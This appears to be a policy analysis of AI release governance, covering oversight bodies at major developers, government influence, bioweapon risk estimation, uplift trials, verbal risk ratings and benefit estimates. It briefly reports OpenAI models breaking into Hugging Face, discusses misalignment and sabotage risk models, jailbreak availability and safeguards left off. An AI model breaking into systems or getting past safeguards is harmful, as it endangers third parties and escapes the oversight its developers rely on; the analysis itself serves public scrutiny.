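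OpenAI has recently added more points at which someone can stop a model from moving forward. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI said it had delayed some models that did not yet meet its safety standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversees the risks of releases in the European Union.

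#### The dispute over the preparedness team

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the newspaper's account, as relayed in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the change came at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biology and for cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share sale.

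OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin, and said that the research leaders for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* didn't withdraw its story. Constantin added OpenAI's reply to her article and acknowledged that she should have asked for comment before publishing.

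Both sides agree that separate leaders handle separate dangers, but they disagree about whether those leaders still form a team. This matters for a release decision because some risks span more than one subject. A model that can break into a laboratory's computers and also plan a biological experiment may be more dangerous than either specialist would conclude alone. The Safety Advisory Group can still get a complete picture if Jain's office combines the assessments, but otherwise the group has to find the connections itself. OpenAI hasn't published enough about the arrangement to show which happens.

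### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

The other large developers described their procedures more briefly in the 2025 policies. At Google DeepMind, an internal governance body had to approve the safety case. Examples in the February 2025 version of the company's framework included its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, led the first, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, led the second with Helen King. These councils could block a release, but their leaders worked for the company that wanted the release.

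At Microsoft, staff sent test results from before and after adding safeguards to the executives in charge of AI governance. They attached a recommendation that covered the remaining risk and the marginal benefits. The executives or their delegates made the decision. Microsoft's board and internal auditors oversaw the process.

At Meta, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more tests or demand more safeguards. Meta's board would find it hard to overrule Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, because he controls a majority of the shareholder votes.

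| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | Can it block a release? | Stake in release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board appoints the chief executive; policy is silent on the officer | Full Risk Report and comments | Yes | Shares in the company |
| Anthropic's board | Shareholders and the Trust | Same papers, usually after the decision | Yes, through its general authority | Some directors own shares |
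| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Same papers, plus regular briefings | Only if rivals' models are central to the case | No shares |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | No | Members are employees |
| OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI's board | The group's recommendation | Yes | Company's growth, though Altman got no shares in the 2025 restructuring |
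| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Reports it asks for | Yes, if it intervenes | The Foundation owns a large stake in the business |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Company management | Safety case | Yes | Members are employees |
| Microsoft's executives | Company management | Test results and recommendation | Yes | Pay partly in shares |
| Meta's leadership team | Company management | Risk assessment | Yes | Pay partly in shares |

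### A test in India without approval

People with the right to block a release can use it only if someone sends them the case. Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve new models before either company released them. In an account published by *The New York Times* in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an unreleased version of GPT-4, without waiting for the board's approval.

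Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that Bing had run small trials that mixed in results from an early version of the model, and that the safety board had not reviewed the trials beforehand.

OpenAI's directors weren't told either, according to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025). Hagey writes that an employee mentioned the missed approval to one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which Altman had not brought it up.

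The trials were small, but the failure would have been the same with a more dangerous model. The safety board depended on the product team to ask for permission, and OpenAI's directors depended on executives to tell them that the team hadn't asked. A more reliable system would make it technically impossible to connect a new model to a product until the reviewers had signed off. None of the five companies commits to this in its policies.

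### What governments can do before release

US companies don't need a federal licence to release an AI model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers, and the UK's AI Security Institute does similar work. If their testers find a dangerous ability or a way around the safeguards, they can tell the company but can't order it to delay the release.

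Christiano's two roles show how small this field is. He brings experience in government testing to OpenAI's safety committee, but he also advises an agency that tests OpenAI's models.

The European Union has more formal power. Since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, have it restricted or withdrawn from the European market. But developers don't need the office's permission to release a model, so the office might not act until the model is on sale. OpenAI has called for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release.

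Intelligence agencies appear to have more influence than these arrangements suggest. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects government systems, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and sometimes slows their release. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", but did not name them or describe the legal basis. If that is right, people outside the developers already decide some releases, for reasons nobody can check.

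#### The request to pause cryptography research

A dispute over encryption in late 2026 shows how this influence works. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were advancing faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal it.

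Reports differ on what the companies did. VandeHei said it was unclear whether all of them had paused. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped in October and that OpenAI and Google had followed in November. It also dated the order to stop to about the start of December, which is too late to explain those pauses unless there was an earlier request.

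OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement on 5 December. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in current encryption while testing unreleased models. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had promptly reported the flaws to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The statement didn't announce a pause, but the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

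The government therefore influenced what the companies published, and possibly what they studied, by making a request without issuing a public order. It may want more control. Wheatley, citing Reuters, wrote that the NSA was considering whether to require security clearances for researchers, and that it wanted to see any new code-breaking discoveries first. Reuters said it was unclear how the agency could enforce clearances for theoretical research. Security experts objected that foreign employees might have to abandon their own work while researchers in other countries carried on.

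The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It helps protect American systems, but it also gathers intelligence by breaking into other people's. Its spies may want to preserve a flaw that defenders want to repair. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that outsiders never know which side of the agency is in charge.

### Whether insiders should decide

The companies have a financial conflict of interest. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described how both Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous. Both were preparing share sales that could break records.

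An example with invented figures shows how this could distort a decision. Suppose hospitals and banks already have a tool nearly as good as Lockpick. A general release would then save defenders only $80 million a year, against $100 million of expected harm, so the public would lose $20 million. The company might collect $30 million in fees and, if courts would make it pay a tenth of the damage from an attack, expect to lose $10 million. It would then gain $20 million a year from a release that left everyone else worse off.

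People who have spent a year building a model, and who own shares in the company, may sincerely read an unclear test result as good news. Executives also have a selfish reason for caution, because a disaster would damage the company, but they would bear only a small part of the harm.

The main defence of the present system is that only insiders know how staff trained the model, which tests failed and what a safeguard was designed to do. An outsider can't work this out from a system card alone, and giving many outsiders full access would make the model easier to steal.

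This is a good reason for insiders to write the case, but a weaker reason for them to make the final decision. They know more partly because the company controls who sees the evidence, and they have no special knowledge of some relevant facts. For example, a hospital's security team may know better than Anthropic how much Lockpick would help it. Being good at training models also doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much risk the public should bear.

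OpenAI's attempt to give outside evaluators access shows how difficult it is to share the evidence. In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four participants. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that their access was much narrower than an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

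OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Even so, if a company limits what outsiders can learn, it can't fairly use their lack of knowledge as a reason to make the decision alone.

If an outside body made the decision, it might be too cautious or too slow. Officials would get the blame for approving a model that later caused a disaster, but if they held one back, few people would ever know which attacks it would have prevented. The 30 days that Anthropic allows its reviewers is a long time when companies release new models every month or two.

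A compromise would let executives decide but give an independent body with full access the power to delay a release. OpenAI's safety committee comes closest, although its proceedings are secret and its parent foundation profits when the company does. Executives sometimes hold models back on their own, as OpenAI's did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But the companies choose which delays to announce, and none has published a list of releases it made despite staff objections.

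## Estimating catastrophic harm that has not happened

Nobody is known to have started a pandemic with the help of an AI model, so developers can't estimate the chance of one by counting past cases. Instead they break an imagined catastrophe into smaller events, judge how likely each one is, and combine the judgments.

### From a named threat to a rating

The method has six steps. This example uses invented figures for ten governments that might each build a new biological weapon in the next ten years.

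1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how a model would help them.
2. Split it into events that must all happen. A government must try to build the weapon, succeed, and then use it or let it escape.
3. Judge the probability of each event, assuming the earlier ones have happened. With a 5% chance of an attempt, 4% of success and 10% of use, the chance for one government is 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.10, or 2 in 10,000. For all ten it is about 20 in 10,000.
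4. Judge what the model changes. If it raises the chance of success from 4% to 6%, the total rises to 30 in 10,000, so the model adds 10 in 10,000.
5. Subtract the effect of safeguards. If filters and vetting remove 80% of the added risk, 2 in 10,000 remains.
6. State a rating, such as "very low".

The fourth step is easy to get wrong because a model can change the probability of several events at once. For example, governments that expect to succeed are more likely to try. If the model also raises the chance of an attempt from 5% to 8%, the total probability becomes 48 in 10,000, and the model adds 28 in 10,000 instead of 10.

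The first step, listing the threats, matters too, because developers don't estimate the harm from threats they leave out. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concentrated on chemical and biological weapons because knowledge can greatly speed up their development, whereas the main difficulty in building nuclear weapons is getting the materials. It gave biological weapons priority because catastrophic harm from chemical weapons would probably require many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities a chance to notice.

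One of the few numbers Anthropic has published concerns the fifth step. The company expected highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks that work on almost any dangerous question to be available on at most one day in every 5 to 10. It thinks an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works only now and then would have limited use. As of February 2026, it knew of no public jailbreak of this kind since May 2025, although it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the ones its hired testers found.

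That number covers only people who have to get past the filters. Anthropic had also exempted some customers from them, including up to 10,000 users at one life sciences company. When Anthropic wrote the February report, it had missed that about 50,000 contractors had been using its models without the biological filters for months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

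### Anthropic's chain for novel biological weapons

The February report applies this method to a scenario in which a well-resourced team designs a new weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic names three steps: an attempt to develop the weapon, success, and deliberate or accidental release. It calls each step plausible and the whole sequence "highly unlikely", but gives no probabilities.

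According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed commentary by thezvi (2026), the August 2026 report went further. The first four rows below show the results of multiplying the figures in that commentary.

| Event | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One actor attempts to design such a weapon | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Use or accidental release within a decade | 5% | 20% |
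| All three, per actor per decade | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Overall range, per decade | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

Both ends of the overall range are ten times the corresponding figures for one actor. That would fit ten actors with equal odds, but the commentary gives no number of actors, and its author asks how many Anthropic had in mind.

These figures can't be confirmed from the February report, because "highly unlikely" could describe either 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 50. thezvi quotes a passage from the August report that lists the same three events in nearly the same words, but the percentages are a paraphrase. The percentages are best treated as a guide to how uncertain Anthropic is.

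The commentary argues that most of the figures are too low. On the likelihood of an attempt, it points out that Anthropic itself believes secret weapons programmes exist, because Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active programmes for offensive biological and chemical weapons. A state could run such a programme without trying to design something worse than any known disease, so this doesn't prove that the first event has happened. But a state that already has the laboratories and is willing to break the treaties seems more than 10% likely to try. If the chance is 50% and the high estimates for the other two events are right, that state alone would bring the risk to 1 in 100 per decade.

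A single range for the chance of success is harder to defend, because that chance should depend on how much the model helps. If 1% to 10% describes the world without AI, Anthropic needs a second range for the world with AI. If the range already includes AI, nobody can use it to tell how much of the danger comes from the model.

The range may also be too wide. The 1 in 200,000 figure requires all three low estimates to be right, and the 1 in 500 figure requires all three high ones. If each true value is equally likely to lie anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, and the three errors are unrelated, the product has a 90% chance of falling within a band about 30-fold wide, compared with 400-fold for the full range. But the errors are probably related, because someone who underestimates how much AI can help a weapons laboratory will tend to underestimate both attempts and successes.

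#### What a 400-fold range does to a comparison

According to thezvi, Anthropic expects such a weapon to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic cites an estimate that $13.8 trillion of economic output was lost to COVID-19 by 2024, so $140 trillion is a reasonable figure for the new weapon. The expected harm is then $700 million a year if the probability is 1 in 20,000 per decade, and $280 billion a year if it is 1 in 50 per decade.

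Suppose that a model accounts for a tenth of this risk and that releasing it would bring benefits of $10 billion a year. At the low end of the range, the expected harm from the model is $70 million a year, and the benefits are more than 100 times larger. At the high end, the expected harm is $28 billion a year, nearly three times the benefits. Better estimates of the benefits wouldn't show whether they outweigh the harm unless they came out below $70 million or above $28 billion. A break-even calculation gives the probability of catastrophe at which the expected harm would equal the benefits, so developers at least don't have to choose one figure from the range.

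If a decision-maker thinks 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 are equally likely to be right, the average is about 1 in 100, and almost all of it comes from the higher figure. The expected harm therefore depends mostly on how much weight the company gives its own worst-case estimate. The commentary objects to treating 1 in 50 as a cautious upper limit, since its author would put the risk higher even without AI.

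### Uplift trials and the decision on Claude Opus 4

Uplift is the easiest of these quantities to test. In an uplift trial, researchers give similar people the same task but let only some of them use the model.

Anthropic ran such a trial before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. As Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes it, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. Others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps. Anthropic later published these scores:

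| Help available | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |
| Anthropic's threshold for stronger protections | about 70% | 2.8 |

Opus 4 scored below the threshold, and every participant made critical errors. Anthropic still applied stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released the model. These included filters to block help with biological weapons and tighter security for the model's weights.

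According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the rule in force at the time required the higher standard if a model had reached the threshold or if the company had not yet established that it was "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic couldn't show that Opus 4 was clearly safe enough for the weaker protections, so the model needed the higher standard even without proof that it was dangerous.

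The published margins of error put the Opus 4 group's score between 50% and 76%, a range that includes the threshold of about 70%. The Sonnet 4 group scored 53% at most, so Anthropic could leave that model under the weaker protections. The ratio also depends on a small control group, which had only the internet. If that group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the Opus 4 group's 63% would have been over the threshold.

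The fact that every participant made critical errors is not very reassuring either. If one in ten people like these could write a workable plan with the model's help, a group of ten would still contain no successes about a third of the time.

Anthropic had other evidence as well. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tasks related to acquiring viruses. Some outside testers also told the company that the model behaved differently in kind from any they had tested. Anthropic had already decided to apply the new protections to its next top model, partly to practice using them before they became necessary.

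The precaution also had fairly small drawbacks. The filters would block some legitimate questions and need a moderate amount of extra computing, but Opus 4 still went on sale, and Anthropic could remove the protections if further tests showed that the model didn't need them. "Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard for adding a filter, but it would be much harder to accept as a standard for keeping the model off the market, because a trial with ten people in each group can rule out very little.

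Few developers had even this much evidence. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for such trials at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu, and listed only Anthropic's. Anthropic has since used this trial sparingly. For Claude Opus 4.6, its top model in February 2026, it reported the old Opus 4 result. It explained that it saves these expensive trials for less capable models that might qualify for weaker protections, since its top models get the stronger ones anyway.

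### When models outgrow the tests

Most tests of dangerous knowledge are much cheaper than an uplift trial. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that a computer can mark. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Benchmarks are the only tests that outsiders can easily use to compare companies or track progress.

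A benchmark can help show that a model is safe only while the model does badly on it. By February 2026, Anthropic's models were doing too well on many benchmarks for those benchmarks to help. Opus 4.6 scored 48% on a virology test with images, compared with 22% for human experts. It scored 0.60 on questions about creatively engineering harmless organisms, compared with 0.14 for people with doctorates. Anthropic still judged that the model couldn't give substantial help to a team designing a new weapon.

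That may well have been right, since answering questions is different from running a weapons project for months. Anthropic said it didn't know how skilled the attackers would be, and it could test the model only on harmless stand-ins for the real tasks. But its judgment now depended mainly on experts' opinions of the model's work. They found Opus 4.6 fast and knowledgeable but poor at telling good ideas from implausible ones. In a separate trial, people with doctorates tried to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Their protocols contained an average of 5.6 critical failures, above the 1.8 that Anthropic required to rule out the danger.

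Later models made the judgment harder. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests, reports a trial in which no participant's plan was both plausibly workable and much improved by the model's help. By the time of Mythos 5, Anthropic called its finding that the model fell short of the novel-weapons threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic again found that the next version, Mythos 5.1, fell short of the threshold, "with some uncertainty".

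In *Review of the CB risk determination*, outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic's determination for Mythos 5.1 but worried about the evidence behind it. They estimated that fewer than ten experts may have provided the decisive opinions, with only three of them assessing the model's help with chemical weapons. Anthropic had not added an automated test for the novel-weapons threshold since May 2026. The reviewers also suspected that one existing test underrated the model, because they calculated that the human participants had received 2 to 10 times as many resources as the model. They wanted outsiders to check the private evidence.

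The wording of a threshold matters more when the evidence consists of opinions. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, The Next Web reported. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 could significantly help such attackers would seem to meet the old wording, but the company says the model doesn't meet the new one. There are good reasons to want a threshold that describes a more specific danger, but the change also let Anthropic keep saying "not crossed" about a model it considered more dangerous than earlier ones.

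Experts disagree about the models, and also about how much making a weapon depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by working in a laboratory and struggle to put into words. If weapon-making does depend on it, a chatbot can give an amateur only limited help. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on this idea. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb, and argue that language models can put the key elements of such technical work into words. One bomb-maker's case can't show how many people could do the same with a virus, but it does count against assuming that written instructions are never enough.

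The problem also arises outside biology. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument about automated research did not account for the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

### What "very low but not negligible" tells a reader

Anthropic states its final risk estimates in words. In February 2026, it rated the risks from known chemical and biological weapons and from sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from novel weapons "low", with substantial uncertainty.

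A reader learns from these phrases that Anthropic worries more about novel weapons than known ones and doesn't claim to have removed the danger. Describing a risk in words can also be more honest than giving a number. If the experts have no good basis for choosing between 1% and 10%, a figure such as 3.7% would suggest knowledge that nobody has.

But nobody outside the company can tell how likely a "low" risk is. Even thezvi, who read the August report closely, found no strict definition separating "very low" from "low" or "medium". The report rated the risk from weapons "low", alongside estimates for novel weapons as high as 2% per decade. Most people wouldn't call a 2% chance of something ten times worse than COVID-19 a low risk. The rating covers what Anthropic's models contribute, which may be a small part of that 2%, but readers can't tell how small from the rating.

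The ratings are also too coarse to show change. In a trial report on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage "very low, but not completely negligible". It used almost the same phrase in February 2026 for Opus 4.6, a considerably more capable model. The risk may have stayed the same, but it could also have tripled without changing the rating.

A rating can change without any visible change in the argument for it. In one version of its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that its assessment of alignment risk "remains that risk is very low". In another version, the sentence is the same except that "very low" is "low". When Anthropic raised its overall misalignment rating to "low" in August, it said its arguments probably still supported "very low".

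Estimates given in words become a bigger problem when an argument has several parts. In the August report, Anthropic set out the risk from misaligned models almost as a formula, multiplying the probability that each kind of misalignment exists by the harm it would cause and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model (2026)*, a post on LessWrong, notes that this was the most formal of the report's three threat models.

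However, the entries in the formula were phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another takes it to mean 1 in 20, their results will differ 50-fold even though both accept every sentence of the argument. A company that used numbers would at least discover this kind of disagreement among its own staff before publishing.

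### Research that puts numbers on the risk

Some researchers have tried to turn test results into probabilities. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from GovAI, estimates the risk from lone attackers by combining past cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events. In its main scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%.

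The report estimates the extra harm at 12,000 expected deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion. Readers can work out the assumptions behind these figures. An increase of 0.85 percentage points leads to 12,000 expected deaths only if the average epidemic kills about 1.4 million people. Dividing $100 billion by 12,000 gives a value of roughly $8 million per death. Someone who expects smaller epidemics can replace the 1.4 million and recalculate, which is impossible with a rating of "low".

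An extra $100 billion a year from lone attackers with known viruses falls within the range of $700 million to $280 billion calculated above for a new weapon, so attacks with known viruses could be the larger danger even though they are less spectacular.

The GovAI report's model starts from the share of people who could actually make the virus. Anthropic's uplift trial doesn't provide that figure because it measured average marks for a written plan. Marks rose from 25% to 63%, but every participant made critical errors, so the share who could have succeeded might not have changed at all.

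A trial that measured success directly would have to be much larger. Suppose 5% of graduates can complete a harmless stand-in for the task without AI and 15% can do it with AI. Researchers would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

A strict numerical limit would require even more evidence. Suppose a regulator allowed a model to add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. If the risk rises in proportion to the number of capable people, the GovAI figures imply a limit of about 1.2 percentage points of uplift. A trial would need roughly 6,000 people in each group to detect a difference that small. No developer could run that trial for every new model, so developers would still need expert judgment to decide whether a model met the limit.

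Other researchers ask experts for the probabilities directly. Longterm Wiki's *Bioweapons* summarises a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which experts estimated that advances in AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. They also thought that safeguards could bring the risk nearly back to its original level. If safeguards work as well in practice as the experts assumed, a company could remove most of the added risk without withholding the model.

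The survey and the GovAI model give similar estimates of the increase, about fivefold and sevenfold. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both rely on expert opinion, and the experts may share mistaken beliefs about how hard it is to make a virus.

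## Estimating benefits spread across many people

The benefits of a new model begin on the day of its release, while a catastrophe may never happen. Millions of people benefit, mostly in small ways, such as saving an hour at work. This should make the benefits easier to estimate than the harm, but developers have published much less about them. Anthropic has published the fullest argument about benefits, which takes up about four pages out of a hundred in its February 2026 Risk Report.

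### Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier

In those pages, Anthropic argues that building some of the world's most capable models lets it do good in three ways.

A developer can put extra effort into especially beneficial uses, such as medicine and education. Anthropic gives nonprofits discounts of 70% to 75%. It has also built connectors that let Claude search the scientific literature, and says more than 10,000 scientists used them in 28 days.

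A company that has to compete can make safety practices workable. A rival is unlikely to copy a safeguard that makes a product slow or expensive, and lawmakers may hesitate to require one. Anthropic says that reducing the slowdown and expense takes repeated trials inside such a company, and that otherwise "we would simply be theorizing". Its examples of this work include its filters against jailbreaks, a free tool called Petri for testing how models behave, and the Responsible Scaling Policy.

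Anthropic can also inform the world about AI. It publishes test results and data on how people use AI at work, and it advises governments. It believes people take its warnings more seriously because it builds leading models. This work would be useful even if no other developer copied its safety practices.

Anthropic rightly tries to count only the benefits it adds beyond what the rest of the industry provides. But a company six months behind the leaders could also offer discounts to charities or publish data about jobs. To show what staying at the frontier is worth, Anthropic would have to estimate how much less of this work it could do if it fell behind. It doesn't estimate the value of any of the three benefits or their total. It says its position is not something to preserve "at all costs", but it doesn't say what sacrifice would be too great.

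The same success also speeds up AI development, because other developers can train their models on Claude's answers, learn from Anthropic's methods, and raise money more easily now that Anthropic has shown that AI sells. Anthropic says faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but may also help democracies keep their lead over authoritarian states. It can't put a value on this effect and doesn't claim to know whether it is good or bad overall.

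A bigger problem for release decisions is that these benefits come from having Anthropic at the frontier, not from releasing any particular model. Suppose they are worth $5 billion a year, and Anthropic releases a model that adds $100 million of benefit and $400 million of expected harm. The company's net benefit is still $4.7 billion, so it passes the test, although the world would have been better off without that release.

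Anthropic called the section brief and said its decisions might depend more on it if the risks from its models rose. A rough argument is good enough while the risk is tiny, because almost any benefit will exceed it. But this plan delays the careful estimate until the risks are high, when the company will have the most to lose from an unfavourable answer.

### The August version

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating and gave a longer list of benefits, which thezvi summarises. The list includes Anthropic's limits on using its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for state safety laws, its work on the character and welfare of its models, and its decision to give Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. Anthropic again concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test.

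Some of the items listed as benefits are reductions in risk. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic kept its new model from general release until safeguards were ready. That reduced the harm from Anthropic's own model, which the residual risk should already reflect. Counting the reduction as a benefit too would count it twice, except where the delay gave defenders a head start or led other companies to do the same.

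The list also includes Anthropic's research and policy proposals on job losses caused by AI. In the discussion under *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, readers noted that the report largely leaves out job losses as a risk. Anthropic therefore gets credit for studying job losses, without a deduction for any part it plays in causing them. The report leaves them out because it covers only catastrophic risks, but then it should limit the benefits it counts in the same way.

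Whether a model's benefits justify building it can depend on which argument is used. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of an unreleased model for coding and for generating data. Customers can't use Model 2, so its estimated direct benefit to them would be zero. The frontier argument can still justify building it, because the model helps Anthropic keep up with its rivals.

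### What an estimate for one release would need

To estimate the benefit of a single release, a company has to compare the new model with the next best one that users could choose instead. The improvement may be small even if the new model is extremely useful. This is why Lockpick, the hypothetical flaw-finding model in the earlier example, offered much less benefit when hospitals and banks already had a similar tool.

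Benefits to defenders should be estimated separately because they also reach people who never use the model. Anthropic's figure of more than 33,000 serious software flaws is a starting point, but a flaw does no damage until someone exploits it. Suppose defenders repair half of the 33,000, other tools would have found half of those in time, and attackers would have exploited 2% of the remaining 8,250. The model has then prevented 165 attacks. If attackers would have exploited only 0.2%, it has prevented about 17. The number of flaws found is the same in both cases, so it can't show which estimate is more accurate.

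How much benefit a delay loses depends on how long the benefits would last. In the earlier table, a general release of Lockpick brought $400 million a year more in benefits than a restricted one, so each month of delay would lose about $33 million in benefits. The loss could be smaller, because a hospital that finds a flaw a month late can still repair it, and is harmed by the delay only if an attacker gets in first. But if a rival will release an equally good model in six months, Lockpick's advantage lasts only that long, and a month's delay removes a sixth of it.

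A total also doesn't show who receives the benefits. A large bank with its own security staff could use Lockpick from the first day, while a village clinic without security staff might gain nothing and would still face attackers who had the model.

Measuring benefits in money can understate their value to poor people. In its 2026 Public Benefit Report, Anthropic describes how a team from the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, used Claude to turn paper clinic registers in Burkina Faso into digital charts. The charts showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. If an economist valued this work by what the women could pay for it, the estimate would be close to zero. Lives saved can't be counted yet either, because the team is still investigating the gap.

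### What Americans would want in return for giving up AI

Economists have made more progress measuring the value of AI to ordinary users. They estimate consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to people and what they pay for it. If a chatbot is worth $30 a month to someone who pays $20, the surplus is $10. Many people use chatbots for free, so most of the value doesn't appear in sales figures.

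Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an early estimate by the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson that Americans got about $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024. Four leading companies earned roughly $7 billion from generative AI in the United States that year.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues made a newer estimate in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026). In March 2026, they surveyed about 1,900 American users and asked each whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum, one of seven between $1 and $500. The researchers drew a curve from the share who refused each sum and used it to calculate the average amount users would want. They multiplied that average by the number of users and by 12 to get a yearly total.

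| Survey | Average value per user per month | US users | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $98 | 99 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | 115 million | $172 billion |

The newest estimate of generative AI's value, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the growth in total value came from new users.

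These numbers are far better than a list of good works, but they depend heavily on the minority of users who value AI most. In March 2026, half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11. If everyone valued it at that amount, the total would be $16 billion instead of $172 billion. But 12% of respondents refused even $500. The researchers capped each person's value at $500, so this group would contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average. If those people wanted $1,000 each, the total would rise to about $255 billion.

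The question was also hypothetical, so nobody had to give up their account, and people may answer differently when real money is at stake. The respondents came from an online panel and may use technology more than most people. On the other hand, people may forget the AI inside search engines and other services, which would make the estimate too low. The survey measures only what users think AI is worth to them, so it leaves out company profits, faster scientific discovery, addiction and the loss of skills.

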